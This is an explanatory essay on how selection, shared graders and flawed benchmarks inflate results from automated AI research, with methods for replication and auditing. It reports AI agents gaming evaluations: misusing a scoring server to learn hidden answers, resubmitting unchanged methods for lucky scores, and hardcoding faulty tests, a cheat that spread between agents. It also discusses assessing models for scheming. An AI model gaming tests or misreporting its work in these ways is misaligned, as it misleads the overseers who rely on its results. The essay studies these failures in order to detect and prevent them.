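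The comparison with people is unequal because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation, which is the repeated selection described earlier. Some agents misused the scoring server to learn hidden answers. Limiting submissions prevented such behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

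The recovered gap is measured relative to how much correct labels would raise accuracy, so luck can contribute more when that increase is small. If correct labels would raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, a difference of 0.74 in the recovered gap is 14.8 points of accuracy, which is too much for chance selection alone to explain on a test of reasonable size. If they would raise it only from 60% to 65%, a lucky gain of one point would add 0.2 to the recovered gap. Wen and colleagues chose the two models partly because the gap between them was substantial, so much of the agents' lead on this dataset is probably real.

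A better test is to try the methods on other tasks. The researchers took two methods from the chat task and applied them to checking mathematics and computer code, changing only their settings. The better one outperformed the human-tuned baselines on both. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, probably because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

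Wen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system to try one of the leading methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. The score rose by half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers. That may be right, but so far the large gain has been shown only on one dataset and one pair of small models.

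### Why the out-of-distribution test missed shortcuts

Each of the three tasks included an out-of-distribution test, which used data that differed in some way from the training data. The mathematics test used problems from the AIME competition, and the code test used harder problems from the same collection. Methods that relied on shortcuts still passed these tests.

In the mathematics task, a model had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could do well by counting answers without checking any mathematics. In the code task, the proposed programs came from several language models, some better than others. The agents learned to group the programs by the model that had probably written them and judge each group as a whole.

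Neither shortcut depends on the problem's topic or difficulty. The tests changed the problems but apparently not how the proposed answers were produced, so the patterns remained. Including problems where the most common answer is wrong could expose the first shortcut. To expose the second, a test would need as many correct programs as incorrect ones from each model.

Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty would not predict correctness. The agents still found patterns the researchers had not predicted, so the team ran the main search only on the chat task, whose out-of-distribution questions came from two separate benchmarks. A method could pass that test by a shortcut only if all the datasets shared the pattern it used.

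### A search over ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), separated the search more fully from the final test. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Across all ten faults, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

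For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win through a lucky result on one benchmark alone. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success.

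Chen and colleagues say these figures are too high, because each winner is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The study's benchmarks average about 200 test examples. By a rough calculation, if the untrained model scores 50% on a benchmark of that size, the best of 150 useless methods would seem to close about 19% of the gap by luck. Requiring several benchmarks to improve together makes this much less likely, and luck of this size cannot explain a result such as the 82% for deception.

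Each fault had a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than the winning scores. The researchers then used these held-out benchmarks to choose which leading methods to test further, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the replies. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length, though Claude models both ran and graded these conversations. The gains on the held-out benchmarks also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

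For two faults, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half, and the agents' later records added little safety that Petri could detect. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit, or that progress continues too slowly for four methods to show it. Selection would produce a similar pattern, because luck accounts for more of the differences between high scores as real improvements run out.

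The check for lost abilities shows why agreement between results can matter even when no single result is significant. It rejected a method only if a score fell significantly, which required a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods for all ten faults scored lower on following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, but they all passed. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together probably are not, even given that the measurements used the same 200 prompts.

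### What happened with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether improving several benchmarks at once was necessary. One team of agents saw scores from only one benchmark while working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks from the main study, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and worsened the result on the other by 11.9%.

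They conclude in the text that the method had learned the surface features of one benchmark. But their chart also shows that the method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, a fourth benchmark that the team never saw. It is hard to explain by luck on the first benchmark alone why the method transferred well to one unseen test and not at all to two others.

The experiment on harmful requests was larger, and its result was clearer. Each of three teams of eight agents worked with a different benchmark. In the three teams, the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of the teams' benchmarks, the methods that closed the largest share of the gap also tended to cause refusals of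 harmless requests, and a separate check rejected these methods.

Using several benchmarks gives more protection if they can go wrong in different ways. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. They also required it to differ from other benchmarks that tested for the same fault in at least one of four ways: its subject, how its data was produced, its grader or its format. Two accepted benchmarks could therefore still share a grader. Finding no wrong labels in a sample of 25 would also be compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

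### How cheating can spread between agents

The August study also monitored the agents for cheating and confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One of these repeats reached the top three for its fault, but none was reported as a winner. An AI monitor identified the cases, so there may have been others.

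A few cheats can affect many results if agents learn from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A correct program failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule, for example by writing code to recognise the test and return the expected wrong answer. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test.

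Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' programs, which a harness had labelled accepted or rejected based on whether they passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In at least one experiment, every agent who cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied programs would not have found the connection. To an observer counting passes, many different programs would have appeared to show that the problem was solvable as written.

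Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after a warning from one honest teammate and 2 after warnings from two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

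The results may not apply to every research programme. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next. Still, the risk is relevant wherever agents share scores and code, as they did on AgentRxiv and in both Anthropic studies.

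### Auditing a record of attempts

An audit for selection starts with the complete log from the scoring server, including failed runs, repeated seeds and abandoned projects. Counting only published reports can greatly understate the number of attempts. If 40 reports each describe the best of ten attempts, the top result is the best of 400. The log should also show which attempts built on earlier ones and which agents had read about the winning method before proposing something similar.

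An auditor can make a first estimate of the false gain from stored answers, without new experiments. The auditor splits the test questions randomly into two halves, finds the method with the highest score on one half, and looks up its score on the other. The average drop over many random splits shows how much of the winner's score comes from being chosen on those questions. This drop will be somewhat larger than for the full test, because scores on half the questions are noisier. But if agents developed the methods adaptively, the methods are already fitted to both halves, and the estimate can be much too low.

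After an adaptive search, the team needs to test the winner and the baseline on questions the search did not use. If the two methods differ on 21% of the questions, the margin of error on the measured gain is about 4 points either way with 500 new questions and about 2 points with 2,000. The team should settle the method, its settings and the number of runs before seeing any new scores. If it uses those scores to choose among several finalists, they are no longer a clean test, and it needs to test the chosen finalist on another set of new questions.

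## Designing a replication that could expose a shared flaw

A replication can expose a flaw only if it changes the part of the experiment that contains the flaw. Testing the winning method on new questions shows whether its score on the old ones was due to luck, but if the replication keeps the same grader and harness, a fault in either will also affect the new scores.

### What each kind of replication can reveal

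| What changes | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same code, data and seed) | Invented numbers, missing files, steps that nobody recorded | Faults in the code, questions or grader |
| The random seed | A lucky run | The same faults, and luck in the choice of questions |
| The code, rewritten from its description | Bugs in the training code, baseline or harness | Wrong or leaked answers, biased grading |
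| The questions | Leaked questions, wrong entries in the old key, selection on the old test | Harness bugs, a biased judge, mistakes that the new key repeats |
| The grader | Wrong entries in the key, unfair tests, a biased judge | Leaked questions, bugs in the training code |

In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard withdrew one agent program's results from its TAU-bench Airline page because the program's file of worked examples contained test questions. Every rerun with a new seed would have repeated the leak. Someone who rewrote the program from scratch with new examples would probably have seen the score drop.

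The table applies only if the new parts are made independently of the originals. A programmer who rewrites the method but keeps the old code for loading data also keeps its bugs. New questions won't expose the hypothetical rounding error if the people who write the new answer key also round their fractions.

### Changing one part at a time

Suppose a technique gains 8 points over the baseline. A team could build an entirely new experiment and find no gain, but it would not know which of the two experiments was at fault. Four comparisons can narrow this down, each with both the technique and the baseline:

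1. Grade the stored answers again with a newly written grader.
2. Run the original code on new questions, with the original type of grader.
3. Run rewritten code on the original questions, with the original grader.
4. Change all three parts.

| New grader | New questions | New code | All new | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | The technique works, or the old and new parts share a flaw |
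| None | Gain | Gain | None | The old grader favoured the technique, or the new one misses real gains |
| None | None | Gain | None | The old key had wrong entries (new questions need new answers too) |
| Gain | None | Gain | None | The old questions had leaked or happened to suit the technique, or the new ones are too easy or too hard |
| Gain | Gain | None | None | A bug produced the gain, or the new code omits something important |
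| Gain | Gain | Gain | None | Two old parts can each produce the gain alone, or the new set-up cannot detect one |

The last row shows why the fourth comparison is needed. If the invented example had both the faulty key and the harness that cut off answers at the slash, replacing only one would have left the false gain in place.

The team should decide beforehand how small a gain it will treat as no gain. If the gains on two separate sets of questions each have a margin of error of 4 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.7 points (4 × √2). A fall in the gain from 8 points to 5 is within that margin, so it would prove little.

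### Control runs

Several rows of the table don't show whether the old part or the new one is faulty. Control runs, for which the team knows the right result in advance, help determine which.

The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in TAU-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks it passes are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, so the correct result is to leave the bookings as they are. It passes 6% of the retail tasks. WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, has a similar weakness, because its AI judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A".

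Refusing an impossible request is the right outcome, so these passes aren't all errors in the answer key. But the agent never looked up the rules, and a technique that only made agents less likely to act could raise the score in every experiment that used the benchmark. Reporting the do-nothing score alongside the others would expose this problem. The SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, BIRD and Cybench papers reported no such score.

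Repairs have been uneven. Zhu and colleagues fixed one benchmark themselves, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. Its grader had searched the database log for a certain command without checking that the command had run. Agents could also use a shortcut to reach a supposedly forbidden server. The repairs removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points.

TAU-bench's maintainers now mark the original release as outdated and added corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* counts more than 75 task fixes and lists wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions, impossible constraints and missing fallback behaviours. *SABER* (2025) also uses a corrected version, and Princeton's page *Benchmark* describes a clean subset of 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Neither Future AGI's list nor Princeton's list of excluded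 faults includes tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Removing other tasks could raise the do-nothing score, to as much as 19 out of 26, so anyone who uses a corrected version should run the control again.

For methods that learn from labelled examples, a second control is to shuffle the training labels and leave the test labels alone. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, given how common each label is. If the new method still beats the baseline, its gain doesn't come from the labels. The random-reward runs on fresh arithmetic problems were this kind of control.

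A planted error tests the checking procedure. Someone alters a copy of the evaluator, for instance by replacing 40 correct fractions in the answer key with rounded decimals, and the people running the replication try to find the fault without knowing what it is. Suppose they find nine in ten planted flaws and raise no false alarms, and that the real evaluator starts with a 5% chance of being flawed. If they then check the real evaluator and find nothing, that chance falls to about 0.5% (0.05 × 0.1 / 0.955). If they find only half the planted flaws, it falls only to 2.6%. Both figures assume natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably optimistic.

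The last control is a method known to work, with an effect about as large as the one in dispute. If this method shows no gain on the new evaluator, a null result for the disputed technique is uninformative. The evidence that the method works must come from a source other than the original evaluator. For individual tasks, a reference solution serves as the same kind of control. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites that later changed, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered a leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Regular runs of a reference solution would have exposed the broken tasks.

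*Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses several controls when it tests agents that try to improve on published models. People first verify a reproduction of each published baseline. The test then compares the agents' results with that baseline and with a version that has only had its settings tuned, which shows how much of a gain needed a new idea. A separate agent computes the scores with the standard evaluator, and another inspects the logs for cheating.

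### How much a second evaluator adds

In the earlier model, an evaluator with a 5% chance of a flaw limits the likelihood ratio to 20. Now suppose two such evaluators test the same claim. A flawed evaluator always reports a gain, and a sound one is always right. If the claim is true, both report a gain. If it is false, both report a gain only when both are flawed. If their flaws are independent, this happens in 1 case in 400, so the ratio rises to 400.

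The second evaluator may instead repeat a mistake from the first, perhaps because both authors worked from the same faulty description. If *q* is the chance that each is flawed and *c* is the chance that a flaw in one gets copied in the other, then

probability that both are flawed = *q*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*]

With *q* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.3, this is 0.05 × 0.335, or 0.01675, and the ratio is only about 60. Starting from even odds, ratios of 20, 60 and 400 give probabilities of 95.2%, 98.4% and 99.8%.

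A team that can do twenty runs may need more than one on each evaluator, because real runs are noisy. Suppose the technique gains either 4 points or nothing, each run has 3 points of noise, and the team counts an evaluator as positive if the average gain on it is above 2 points. The table gives the likelihood ratio when every evaluator used is positive.

| Runs on each evaluator | Independent flaws | 30% chance of copying |
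|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 19 and 1 | 51 | 30 |
| 15 and 5 | 149 | 48 |
| 10 and 10 | 218 | 53 |
| Ceiling with ideal runs | 400 | 60 |

An even split is best in both columns, but when copying is likely, five runs on the second evaluator provide most of the benefit. If the evaluators differ only in their graders, the runs don't need to be split, because both graders can grade the answers from all twenty.

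Once the runs are split between evaluators, adding more runs helps little, and the money for another hundred would be better spent on reducing copying or auditing the evaluators. If copied flaws get into every new evaluator, adding evaluators cannot raise the ratio above 67 (1/0.015). Reducing the chance of copying from 30% to 10% would raise the two-evaluator ceiling from 60 to 138. Auditing both evaluators until each had only a 1% chance of a flaw would raise it to 326, even if the chance of copying stayed at 30%.

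### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

The 30% is only an illustration, but software engineers have tested how far separate authorship prevents shared mistakes. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Early reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

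Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

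Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six of the 27 never did, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they can't be explained by students having had the same teachers.

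Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected. They said that the students in the experiment had followed no strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for different solutions. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the critics' experiments counted identical faults but did not test whether programs failed on the same inputs, which different faults can also cause. The 200 tests were used only to admit programs to the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. The critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which would make the programs more alike. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a development method close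 to the critics' own and had one of the critics on the team, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

The reply convinces me only that one cannot assume independence. How strong the dependence is remains open. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Cai and colleagues that had far fewer coincident failures, with better training, a stable specification and a cleaner protocol. Knight and Leveson's calculation also treats all inputs as equally hard, so some of the excess coincident failures may come from inputs that are difficult for everybody. That matters little to somebody relying on two evaluators, since both would still be wrong on the same cases.

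Adding versions still reduced failures in the experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

### When AI agents write both versions

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected.

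Changing the agent system often did not change which inputs a program failed on. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems where both sometimes failed, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a shortcut many programs took to find the smallest circle around three points. They computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large.

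Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one bad program that had failed 10,469 times. Without it, individual programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 224 programming problems and twelve mostly small or older models. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among three programs by one model achieved 27% of the improvement that would have been possible if failures were independent, and mixing models raised this to 44%. Varying the prompts hardly helped. The strongest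 pair of models was slightly less reliable (0.97) than the better of the two alone (0.98).

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of using overall totals where the task depended on how values were arranged. Two evaluators could likewise disagree on many individual answers and still share a flaw.

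Pairing an AI model with a person may prevent more failures than pairing it with another AI model. Almeida and colleagues paired programs and counted a failure only when both failed on the same input. On one problem, among programs that failed on about one in 100,000 inputs, pairing cut failures by a factor of 119 for two AI-written programs, 212 for two human-written programs, and 407 for one of each. Mixed pairs did best in most comparisons, but the study covered only three problems, and estimates at such low failure rates are unstable.

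These figures suggest that asking the same model for a second grader, with a reworded prompt, adds very little independence, though none of them translates directly into a value for *c*, because a coding mistake differs from a flaw in an evaluator. A person or a different model should write the second grader from the original problem, without seeing the first grader's code or description. Ideally, the second grader would also work differently, for example by substituting an answer into the equation instead of comparing it with a key. Running both graders on cases with known answers, including awkward ones, shows how often both are wrong on the same case.

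### Agents that audit research code and claims

Agents can do some of the checking too. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves every step, and audit agents that can search this record and rerun analyses. When the researchers planted errors in the system's claims, an audit agent found them with an F1 score of 96.5%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right. Scientists who worked with the audit agents found 14 times as many real errors as those who reviewed the work by hand.

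The audit agents also found a real fault, which was that the research system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team traced the problem to one round of work, restored an earlier saved state, blocked the access and reran the affected research. This discovery is more persuasive than the score on planted errors, though it is a single case.

Results were weaker on work from outside the auditor's own system. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 188 code repositories written by research agents and excluded 92 that lacked a report, code, data or trained models. In 28 of the remaining 96, people found that the code didn't match the report, most often because the method differed from its description or because test data had leaked into training. The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33, but in eight of those the code still didn't match the report,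 so a check that only reran the experiments would have passed all eight.

Their auditor, ReAgent, compares each claim with the code and then tries to run the experiment. It agreed with the human verdicts on both counts for 70.8% of the repositories, while OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, using the same model, did so for 35.4%. ReAgent caught 23 of the 28 repositories whose code didn't match the report and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 whose code did. An adaptation of the log auditor by Luo and colleagues caught all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories.

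Shen and colleagues check whether a repository supports its report, not whether the experiment was well designed. In the invented example, all fifty reports would pass, because every agent ran the code it described and reported the score it received. An auditor would have to examine the shared evaluator to find the faulty key.

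## Combining dependent results and correcting the record

After checking the shared parts and running a replication, the analyst still has to combine hundreds of results into one judgement. A good first step is to make a table that lists each result with its dataset, grader, harness, source of the baseline score, tested model and agent. Sorting the table by each column in turn groups the results that share a part. For each group, the analyst then asks what evidence would remain if that part were faulty.

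Each entry in the list has to specify the benchmark's version and the sample of questions used, because two results on the same benchmark may differ in either. If a paper copied its baseline from another paper, as Prefix-RFT did from LUFFY, the entry should include the original source.

### The ten results of Anthropic's August study

Chen and colleagues documented their August 2026 study in enough detail to build such a list. In the study, Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small models. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, later ran the study's scoring code on answers from the untrained models and classified the graders. The last column uses their counts, which include the held-out benchmark.

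| Fault | Target model | Benchmarks in the search | Held-out benchmark | Graded by rules / AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | SycophancyEval (two parts), ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 1 / 3 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust (two parts) | InjecAgent | 4 / 0 |
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | Revealed reward, world-affecting reward, rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI | 3 / 3 |
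| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | HarmBench, JailbreakBench (two parts) | StrongREJECT | 0 / 4 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench (European law) | 3 / 1 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | MACHIAVELLI (two parts), InstrumentalEval | MACHIAVELLI (other games) | 3 / 1 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | RAGTruth (two parts), LLM-AggreFact (three parts) | SummEdits | 3 / 3 |
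| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ | 3 / 1 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | Reference letters, biographies, stories with swapped names | Workplace scenes | 0 / 4 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench | 0 / 4 |

Grouping the rows, and adding the parts that all ten results have in common, gives a second table.

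| Shared part | Results that use it | What would remain if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, as researcher and as monitor | All ten | The measured scores, apart from any cheating the monitor missed |
| The evaluator program, which also measured the baselines | All ten | The Petri conversations |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, which runs and grades the Petri conversations | All ten | The search and held-out scores |
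| One set of 700 questions that checks for lost abilities | All ten | The safety gains, but not the claim that the models kept their abilities |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Sycophancy, prompt injection, reward hacking | Tests on a larger Qwen model |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power seeking, reward hacking | For power seeking, InstrumentalEval and Petri. For reward hacking, the search benchmarks and Petri |

How much a shared part matters depends on the claim. A separate program measured the scores, so a weakness in Opus 4.8 as a researcher would not inflate them. But the study tried only one agent model on ten tasks, so it is limited evidence that AI agents in general can do this work. The three Qwen results have a similar limit, because the larger model that confirmed them was also a Qwen model.

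### Whether criticism of MACHIAVELLI applies

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text-adventure games with notes on the consequences of each action. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark measures power as physical energy, money, social influence and influence on other characters' well-being.

Two older criticisms concern the paper that introduced it. Its main comparison used 30 of the 134 games, chosen because high scores in them went with harmful behaviour, and it compared agents trained on each game with language models that had no such training. Neither criticism undermines the August result, which compares one model before and after training, though a narrow choice of games could still limit how widely that result applies.

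The criticism by Guo and colleagues does apply, because they used the study's own version. In that version, the model sees a scene and two options, and fails if it picks the one with more recorded harm. The wording often gives no hint of the harm. In one item, the harmful option is "I'm ready." and the safe one is "How should I sabotage the mission?" The untrained Llama model mostly chose by position. It picked the harmful option 71% to 76% of the time when that option came second, and 16% to 26% when it came first.

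A preference for one position can create a false gain if the harmful option appears more often in the other position. If the harmful option came second in 60% of items, a method that only taught the model to pick the first option would raise the score from about 48% to 60%. If the harmful option came first in exactly half the items, always picking the same position would score 50%. Scoring every item in both orders would rule out this false gain.

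Without MACHIAVELLI, the power-seeking result rests on Petri and on InstrumentalEval, which has only about 30 scenarios. Two AI judges that graded the same InstrumentalEval answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is too little evidence to support a strong claim about power seeking.

Guo and colleagues also found faults in other benchmarks from the study. Open-Prompt-Injection counts an attack as successful only if the model follows the hidden instruction and does the hidden task correctly. The untrained model followed the instruction in 293 of 300 cases. In 83 of the 89 cases that counted as safe, the model had followed the instruction but got the task wrong. A method could therefore raise the score by making the model worse at the hidden tasks.

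The held-out benchmark for social bias uses workplace scenes in which the model is instructed to make clear which of two people, a man and a woman, is more competent. A difference between the two is then scored as bias. A model that ignored the instruction would look fairer, and the winning methods for all ten faults did score lower on following instructions.

Guo and colleagues saw no rubric tampering in 50 attempts by the untrained model. That seems to leave no room for improvement, even though Chen and colleagues had required every benchmark to have some. This discrepancy needs to be explained before anyone relies on the reward-hacking score.

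One person, with no second reader, classified the 311 disputed items and judged that the AI detector was wrong in 25% of them. The faults in Open-Prompt-Injection and the workplace prompt are easy to confirm from the scoring rule and the prompt, so those findings depend less on that person's judgement. Without the two MACHIAVELLI tests and the workplace scenes, seven held-out benchmarks remain, and the top method beat the untrained model on all seven. If a useless method won each test half the time and the tests were independent, it would win all seven once in 128 tries on average. The tests aren't fully independent, because one evaluator program scored them all, but luck is still a poor explanation for seven wins.

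### Three ways to combine grouped results

Clustered standard errors are the simplest correction. Suppose a technique gains 8, 9 and 10 points in three runs on one dataset, 5, 6 and 7 on a second, 2, 3 and 4 on a third, and 1, 2 and 3 on a fourth. The average gain is 5 points. Treating the twelve runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 and a 95% interval from 3.1 to 6.9. To allow for the grouping, the analyst adds up the deviations from the average within each dataset, which gives sums *S* of 12, 3, −6 and −9. With *n* results in *G* groups,

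standard error = √[*G*/(*G* − 1) × sum of *S*²] / *n*

This is 1.58, and with only four groups the interval runs from just below 0 to 10. The twelve runs no longer clearly show that the technique works on datasets of this kind.

The method requires knowing which results belong together, but not how strongly they are correlated. It assumes that the groups are independent, and it becomes unreliable when there are few of them. With one group it gives no answer, because the deviations add up to zero. The ten Petri results form a single group, because the same model ran and graded every conversation.

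Guo and colleagues' data show how grouping can change a conclusion. They compared their detector with an existing grader on 1,360 responses to 39 harmful requests, using kappa to measure how well each agreed with people. The interval for the detector's advantage in kappa was 0.008 to 0.096 when they treated the responses as independent, but −0.024 to 0.090, which includes zero, when they grouped them by request.

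Meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results, and it can also account for correlations between their errors. Suppose three experiments report gains of 8, 8 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 2. If their errors are treated as independent, the average is 6.0, with a standard error of 1.2. If the first two share a dataset and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, each gets a weight of 26% and the third gets 47%. The average falls to 5.2 and its standard error rises to 1.4.

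Analysts seldom know the correlation, so they should try several values. In this example, the average falls from 6.0 to 5.0 as the correlation goes from 0 to 1, so uncertainty about the correlation hardly matters. If the true gain also differs between datasets, a multilevel model can estimate by how much, given enough datasets. But the results must measure the same thing. Averaging a reduction in deception with a reduction in privacy violations would give a number that is hard to interpret.

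Neither method can detect a flaw that all the groups share. A Bayesian network can include such a flaw explicitly. It is a diagram with points for the claim, each shared part and each result, and arrows showing what influences what. The analyst assigns probabilities to each point, such as a 5% chance that the grader is faulty, and a program calculates how the results change the probability of the claim. Bowkis and colleagues cite Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), who propose these networks for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

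| Method | What the analyst must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard errors | Which results share a part | Needs many independent groups |
| Meta-analysis with correlated errors | The correlations, or a range of them | Cannot detect a flaw common to all groups |
| Bayesian network | The chance that each part is faulty, and how likely the results would then be | Leaves out any dependence the analyst has not thought of |

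For a large automated programme, a rough network with five or six shared parts is probably more useful than a precise average. Its probabilities will be partly guesswork, but other people can see them and try their own.

### Ten sound papers with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine this problem in plans for automating alignment research. In these plans, agents would study whether the next, more capable model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. People, and eventually agents, would combine the findings into an overall safety assessment. If the assessment were favourable, the new model would start work, including assessing its successor.

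They imagine ten papers that each report evidence against scheming and contain no mistakes, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of scheming is 20% before the papers, and each paper has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety if the theory is right. Multiplying the ten ratios lowers the risk to about 0.0004%. But suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the papers find, and the papers are uninformative if it is wrong. The risk is then about 10% of 20%, or 2%, nearly 5,000 times higher.

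Another hundred papers based on the theory would leave the risk at 2%, but one paper with the same ratio that didn't need the theory would lower it to 0.7%. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) similarly conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances.

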